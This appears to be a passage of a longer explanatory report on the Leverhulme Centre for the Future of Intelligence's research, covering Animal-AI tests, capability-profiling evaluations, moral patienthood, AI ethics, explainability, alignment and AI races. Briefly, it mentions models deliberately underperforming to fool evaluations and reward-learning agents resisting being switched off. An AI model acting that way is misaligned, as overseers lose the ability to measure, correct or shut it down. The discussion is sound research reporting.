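Nobody could score 100% on this measure, because the points available fall over time. Even so, the children's average was below the average pass mark, so the tasks were harder for them than the organisers had assumed. Voudouris and colleagues had worried about this mistake of exaggerating what humans can do and then holding others to that standard, which they call "anthropofabulation". For instance, people once thought bending a wire into a hook was simple, but children do not do it reliably until they are 8 to 10.

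The researchers also found signs that the agents used shortcuts. Their scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, which should not matter to an agent that can find its way. However, most of the arena's objects had fixed colours, so training could easily have produced agents that relied on colour. The result is better evidence that the agents were brittle than that they had no ability to navigate.

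In *Challenge Accepted* (2019), the Centre described the purpose of the competition as "direct comparisons between animals and AI". The programme had set out to avoid using humans as the measure, but humans were the first living creatures it compared directly with AI. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues still called the study of children a stepping stone towards comparing animals with AI. Animals had solved similar tasks in laboratories, but not in the arena itself.

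In 2023 Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested newer systems in the arena, including Dreamer-v3, then a leading system that learns by trial and error. They reported that complex experiments there were still too difficult for the best AI. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested three language models in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture and replied with short commands to go forwards or backwards, turn, or think aloud. It had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that the children had played.

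The models completed some of the easiest tasks but few of the others. They never did better than the ten best entrants of 2019, and the children did better than the models throughout. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference overall on the first three levels.

The controls partly explain the models' poor results. A model received a new picture only after its commands had finished, so it could miss food at its side if it turned all the way around. It could also send at most 30 sets of commands per test, while the children could steer continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledged that steering might have been harder for the models than the reasoning the tests were meant to measure.

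These models are more than two years old and far behind current ones, and no later run of language models in the testbed seems to have been published. The scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. Researchers are still studying object permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 300-question test of it for AI systems that generate video, and compares 14 of them.

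### From scores to abilities

RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence) ran from 2021 to 2023 and developed better ways to measure what AI systems can do. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the project.

Researchers can infer an agent's abilities from the pattern of its successes and failures. If an agent reaches distant food in the open but fails whenever a wall is in the way, distance is probably not the problem. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 69 simple tasks and 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics. They described what each task required and used the results to estimate a profile of abilities for each agent, without knowing how it had been built. But experts had to work out in advance which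 abilities each task needed, which takes too long for thousands of varied questions.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) automated that step for language models. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people think. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. They then used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale.

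In a classic puzzle, for example, a girl called Sally leaves a marble in a basket and does not see someone move it to a box. To say where Sally will look for it, one has to understand that she falsely believes it is still in the basket. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale. For each curve, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. The curve has roughly this form:

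P = 1 / (1 + exp(k(l − a)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, l is the level of demand, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level-4 questions right.

The resulting profiles can explain failures as well as predict them. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

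To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program on the ratings. Its score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model had answered correctly than to one that the model had got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program averaged 0.84 on questions similar to those it had trained on, 0.81 on new types of task and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained for the same purpose also scored 0.84 on similar questions but 0.79 on new types of task, and it took about 300 hours to train, compared with four seconds for the statistical program.

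The fall to 0.75 matters because people often use AI for things that no benchmark covers. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the method, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% "accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the same measure rather than the share of correct predictions, since the 2025 paper gives 0.88 for GPT-4o.

*Nature* published the study in April (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The Centre's share of the credit is a little unclear. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the study as led by Cambridge, while Microsoft names Princeton and Valencia as its partners and does not mention Cambridge. Several authors listed the Centre as their affiliation, and a Microsoft grant supported the research.

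The *ADELE technical blog* connects the method to the programme's original question by suggesting that humans, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic abilities. So far the study has tested this idea only on language models. The benchmarks also contained few questions about physical space or other minds, so they hardly covered the physical reasoning that the Animal-AI tests were designed to measure. The best model, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so newer models will need harder questions.

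### Safety or the science of mind?

The early work had little to do with safety. Crosby and colleagues presented their tests as a step towards AI with animal-like general intelligence, and hoped that researchers would build it. Success would make AI more capable but not necessarily safer. *Kinds of Intelligence Workshop 1* (Shevlin and Boyle, 2021) announced the programme's June 2021 workshop on non-human minds. The talks covered empathy in great apes, memory, and loving and hating robots, and none of their titles mentioned catastrophic risk.

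The later work on evaluation has a better claim, because a hospital or regulator that can predict where a model will fail can avoid using it for those tasks. *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, by Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, also discusses the safety of language models. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* argues that the method could extend from abilities to propensities, or what a model tends to do, though its writer, a minor contributor to the *Nature* study, admits to a likely bias in the method's favour.

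That extension would matter a great deal for long-term concerns. The current method can predict that a model will make a mistake, but not that it will use an ability against its operators' wishes. If a model deliberately answered badly, the method would record that it lacked the ability. For now, the work is more useful for preventing accidents with existing systems than for keeping control of much more capable ones.

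The promised forecasts of AGI have also been slow to arrive. The closest result is a set of curves in the 2025 paper that show how abilities grow with model size. The gains from size alone looked small between the two largest Llama models. This finding is useful, but it does not predict when AGI will come or how dangerous it will be.

### Consciousness and moral status

The programme's philosophers ask what it would take for a machine to have a mind in the sense that matters morally. Henry Shevlin, who now directs the programme with John Burden, has done much of this work. In a 2019 commentary, *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina called for careful, consistent language in comparisons of artificial and biological intelligence. One of their examples was "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others think and want. The Animal-AI results show the need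 for such care, because an agent that seems to "know" where the food is may only have a habit of going round walls.

Other questions are about how people should treat machines. The Centre's project on consciousness links the subject to the treatment of animals and of people in a persistent vegetative state. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake, as many people think a dog's do. It need not be a person or be responsible for anything, unlike the subjects of the Centre's project on agents and persons.

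In *How Could We Know When a Robot Was a Moral Patient?* (2021), Shevlin proposed a test for whether an artificial system is a moral patient. People already accept some animals as moral patients because of their minds, although nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly. Shevlin argued that, for consistency, people should accept an artificial system as a moral patient to the same extent if it has the same cognitive mechanisms as those animals.

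The strongest objection is that animals and machines may not be comparable. A dog shares ancestors with humans and has a similar nervous system, so it is reasonable to infer that similar mechanisms come with similar feelings, but a computer has neither the ancestry nor the nervous system. If feeling depends on living tissue, a machine could reproduce every relevant mechanism and still feel nothing, and people might then make sacrifices for something that cannot benefit from them.

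Shevlin's argument withstands this objection only if what a mechanism does matters more than what it is made of, and there is no agreed way to find out whether that is so. But anyone who rules out machines because they are not alive is assuming an answer to the same question. The proposal is also hard to apply, because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail is used to describe them. A vague enough description of a dog's memory would fit almost any computer, and a detailed enough one would fit no machine. Shevlin discussed a version of this difficulty in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), which concerns theories of consciousness that scientists developed for humans and now want to apply to other minds.

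## Trust, AI policy and long-term risk

The rest of the Centre's research is about how people should build, use and regulate AI. It covers both near-term and long-term concerns. Several researchers worked on both and argued that they belong together.

### When ethical principles conflict

In 2017 and 2018, companies, professional bodies and public institutions published many lists of ethical principles for AI. Most included the principles that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argued that these lists give little practical guidance. Almost anyone can support "the benefit of humanity", because it commits them to very little. People who value fairness may disagree about what is fair. Principles also conflict, and a list does not settle which should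 take priority.

A House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Taken strictly, this would stop hospitals from using a program that can't fully explain its diagnoses, even if it diagnosed a disease better than doctors do.

Whittlestone and colleagues wanted researchers to study such conflicts, which they called tensions, and they picked out four:

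- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- making decisions more accurate, against treating people fairly and equally
- personalising what people see online, against solidarity and citizenship
- making life easier through automation, against self-actualisation and dignity

In its work with the Royal Free Hospital in London, DeepMind wanted to use AI to diagnose acute kidney injury earlier, but this put the privacy of patients' records at risk.

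Under the approach Whittlestone and colleagues recommend, the hospital would first ask whether the conflict is unavoidable. Perhaps a program could give equally good warnings with fewer records, or with names removed. Better technology or rules could then protect privacy without making the warnings much worse. But if the warnings get worse with every record left out, someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for earlier diagnoses. The hospital could also wait for better methods, but its patients would go without the warnings in the meantime.

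This gives the hospital a clearer question than a list of principles would, but not an answer. Whittlestone and colleagues thought weighing costs and benefits was not enough, because numbers can hide value judgements. They also wanted the public to take part, but did not explain what to do if the public remained divided.

The core grant and the Nuffield Foundation funded the paper. The foundation and the Centre also published a longer report setting out the research needed to improve standards and regulation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*.

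The Centre's researchers also advised the British government directly. The University of Cambridge credits them with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Cora Govett, a senior civil servant, said Stephen Cave had "heavily shaped" the body's early programme of work. Her account is better evidence of influence than the University offers for the work on stories, because her team received the help. It does not show whether the body's later advice changed how anyone used AI.

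### Who uses the explanations

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, such as a program's refusal of a loan. One way to explain a decision is to score each piece of information by how much it affected the result, so an applicant might learn that her debts counted most. Another is to describe a small change that would have altered the result, such as owing £2,000 less.

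Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) to find out who uses such explanations. Two of the authors, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller, were affiliated with the Centre. About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from about 20 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, described how their organisations used explanations.

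The main users of the explanations were the engineers who built the systems, and they mostly wanted to find faults before release. The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use. Five were for engineers, and three were for specialist staff such as loan officers and content moderators. None was for the people applying for loans or writing reviews.

The interviews suggested several reasons for this. A model may rely on a pattern unrelated to the real cause, so its explanation can look wrong to an expert and mislead a customer. Some explanations take too long to compute. Others recommend a change that nobody could make, or risk revealing private training data. Many organisations had also not decided what they wanted an explanation for.

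The sample was not random, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that promotes good practice. They probably cared more about openness than most, so customers elsewhere may have received even less explanation. The interviews are also about seven years old and predate the wide use of language models, which readily produce explanations for their answers that don't always reflect how the answers were generated.

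The researchers then turned to people the explanations were not reaching. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop where academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry tried to agree on a shared vocabulary and discussed how to make explanations more useful.

### Value alignment

The value alignment project was the Centre's most direct work on the loss of human control. It studied how to give AI systems goals that lead to good outcomes for people. According to the Centre, its partners at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley led the project.

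Researchers at Oxford studied "interruptible" agents. A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent people from switching it off, because it earns nothing once it is off. The researchers tried to change the learning process so that the system would not resist. They also studied agents that must give something up to see their rewards. This resembles a common practical problem, because a person may have to spend time judging each piece of the system's work.

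At Berkeley, Russell wanted AI systems to work out what people want by observing them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. For example, a household robot that sees its owner always move a certain vase before cleaning might infer that it should be careful with the vase.

The Future of Life Institute recommended $342,727 for that research. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's centre. The core grant had to cover posts at all four universities, so it was probably a small part of Berkeley's alignment funding.

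The project's partners had their own funding and published under their own names, so it is hard to tell which results came from the Centre. The project connected Cambridge's philosophers and social scientists with technical researchers, but the Centre cannot take much credit for the technical work.

### Autonomous weapons

The project on autonomous weapons was meant to connect people concerned with military AI to experts in international law and the history of arms control. In 2017 a group of government experts began discussing these weapons under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also saw the subject as a way to approach the wider legal question of whether people should let machines make irreversible decisions.

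The project has since ended. The publication closest to its subject is the 2020 handbook chapter on international security law, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Martina Kunz, a research fellow on the Centre's policy project. The core grant supported the chapter, which reviews existing law and the difficulties that new technology creates for regulators. There is no known evidence that the weapons project influenced the UN talks. The University of Cambridge still lists automated warfare among the Centre's research topics.

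### AI races and malicious use

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in late 2017, considered what could go wrong if companies or countries race to build AI, or merely believe they are racing. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut short its safety tests, even if the rival is far behind. Talk of a race can therefore help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. According to CSER, the paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

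Politicians and companies in the United States have largely ignored this advice. Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote a paper on how the technology industry promotes the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that paper, describes companies promoting this idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

The other well-known paper from this period, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), was a much larger collaboration, with 26 authors. It discussed how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when they decide what to study and publish. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed both Cambridge centres as his affiliation, but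 the two lead authors were at Oxford and CSER, so the Centre's part was modest.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

Most of the Centre's long-term work now takes place in AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme it runs with CSER. The programme covers forecasting, governance, safety and security, and the global politics of AI. The Centre says the global politics project also belongs to its programme on narratives and justice.

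The forecasting work includes a role-playing exercise in which people act out how companies, governments and other groups might respond to advances in AI. A 2024 paper drew lessons about AI races from such games. *Artificial Canaries* (2021) recommended agreeing in advance on milestones that would serve as early warnings, named after the canaries that warned miners of poisonous gas. If researchers reached one, governments would know that a larger change might be close and could begin to prepare.

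The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme lists nine papers from 2021 to 2024 under *Futures and foresight*. Four are mainly about measuring or predicting what AI systems can do, and overlap with the Centre's work on evaluation. Jess Whittlestone co-wrote another four, all from 2021 or 2022. Much of this output therefore depended on one person, who was at the Centre from 2018 to 2021.

The programme also advises governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its director, has briefed British ministers, the United Nations and the OECD, and leads projects with Chinese researchers on AI governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025). This work follows the 2018 paper's advice to cooperate, but the work's effect on policy is hard to measure. It is also unclear how the two centres divide the programme's costs.

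### How the Centre saw the divide

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave three reasons for considering near-term and long-term concerns together. Design choices in today's systems may persist in much more capable ones. Governments can use predictions about later changes to prepare now, for instance by retraining drivers who are expected to lose their jobs. Today's rules and institutions may still be in place when more powerful systems arrive.

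Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects appear, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. The table gives rough answers for three examples.

| Concern | AI system | Effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
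| Biased loan decisions | Already in use | Immediate | High | Serious for those refused |
| Disinformation that weakens public decision-making | Already in use, or slightly better | Could build up over years | Moderate to low | Possibly severe |
| Loss of control over superhuman AI | More advanced | Later, and possibly permanent | Low | Extreme |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect problems such as disinformation, which do not fit the labels "near-term" or "long-term" well. They preferred to work on the medium-term and long-term effects of AI that already existed or would exist soon, but said the Centre's work covered a much wider range.

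Their distinction also helps when AI advances quickly. If superhuman AI is only a few years away, the danger is closer but just as extreme and still uncertain. Anyone who ignored it because it was "long-term" would have confused how soon it might arrive with how severe it could be.

### Testing the argument on disinformation

Whittlestone suggested that disinformation could make a society worse at dealing with other threats. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* similarly warns that language models could run fake online identities and damage the information democracy depends on.

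In ten years, a government might need public support to restrict a dangerous AI system, and it may not get that support if years of convincing fakes have taught half the public to distrust all evidence. For this to happen, AI has to make disinformation cheaper or more persuasive, the disinformation has to damage people's ability to agree on facts, and the damage has to last until the emergency. All of this is plausible, so even someone who cares only about long-term risk has a reason to care about disinformation.

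Almost any social problem could affect how a society handles a later crisis, so that alone does not make disinformation the best problem for a value alignment researcher to work on. Justifying the switch would require showing that disinformation has a large effect and that the researcher could reduce it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not show either.

The two groups might also choose different projects on the same subject. Someone concerned with present harm might try to stop fake advertisements that cheat pensioners, while someone preparing for a future emergency might do more good by protecting the news sources people would turn to during it. The Centre's argument is therefore a good reason for the two groups to talk and share some work, but a funder could not use it to decide how to divide money between them.

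*Bridging the gap*, which Matthijs Maas co-wrote, avoids this difficulty with a more modest proposal. Researchers with different priorities could cooperate on particular policies they all want, without agreeing on why.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's criticism

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, announced a $75,080 grant to cover a year of Whittlestone's salary at the Centre. She planned to research how near-term AI policy could have long-term consequences, and to spend about 30% of her time studying machine learning.

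Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision. He praised Whittlestone's independent thinking and liked the four tensions, but wrote that he was "not excited" about the Centre's work. In an addendum he gave his reasons, mostly by criticising Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 article:

- **The definition of long-term concerns was too broad.** It put mass unemployment together with superhuman AI beyond human control, although the stakes in the second case are far higher. The article then took its concrete examples only from the less extreme kind of problem.
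- **The policy ideas were confused.** The article suggested that a legal requirement for explainable AI would direct money towards more transparent systems. Habryka replied that nobody knew how to define explainability well enough, so such a law would be either meaningless or harmful. He also doubted the value of requiring a human to make every decision to kill, and quoted similar doubts from Nick Bostrom, who led the Centre's own Oxford spoke.
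- **The approach could polarise the debate.** Connecting long-term risk to divisive subjects such as unemployment might make it harder for people to cooperate on either.
- **The two subjects need different kinds of thinking.** Habryka compared them to physics and architecture, which deal with many of the same objects but solve different problems. He thought the article played down this difference.

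Habryka read the article as an attempt to reconcile two camps. He worried that such efforts by the Centre and CSER "do not address important underlying issues and may have net-negative consequences". He thought the article's faults were typical of both centres, but admitted that his comments did not justify so broad a claim. He also valued the freedom both centres gave researchers to choose their own subjects.

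His point about the definition is strong. A reader could accept everything in the article about retraining drivers and learn very little about how to keep control of a superhuman system. His case against regulation is weaker, because he started from the view that there was "no good AI regulation a government could establish today". The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues partly contradict him. Companies wanted explanations in order to comply with current or expected rules, and banks had to audit their models, so regulation was already changing what they did. But the explanations seldom reached customers, which supports his warning that a vague requirement may not achieve its purpose.

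Whittlestone replied in the comments on the announcement. She accepted that there were "probably some fundamental differences in approach" but thought that much of the disagreement might come from misunderstanding or poor communication. She wrote that both centres could do more to explain their goals, and offered to discuss the article and the Centre's wider work elsewhere. She did not answer Habryka's objections one by one. Her paper with Prunkl, published about six months later, is the closest thing to an answer on the definition, because it separates how extreme a problem is from when it will arise.

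### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought long-term risk already received too much attention. In a 2016 newspaper article, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum, 2018, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*). She pointed out that such warnings had attracted millions of dollars while algorithms were already discriminating by race and sex. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

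Crawford and Ng criticised the field in general, not the Centre, which did a good deal of work on the present harms that concerned Crawford. Whether long-term work takes money from research on present harms depends on the funder. The Long-Term Future Fund exists to support work on the long-term future, so its $75,080 would probably not have gone to a study of biased loan decisions. The Fund also stated that the grant did not replace money the Centre would have provided. The Centre could choose how to spend its core grant, however, so money it spent on one researcher's salary was not available for another's.
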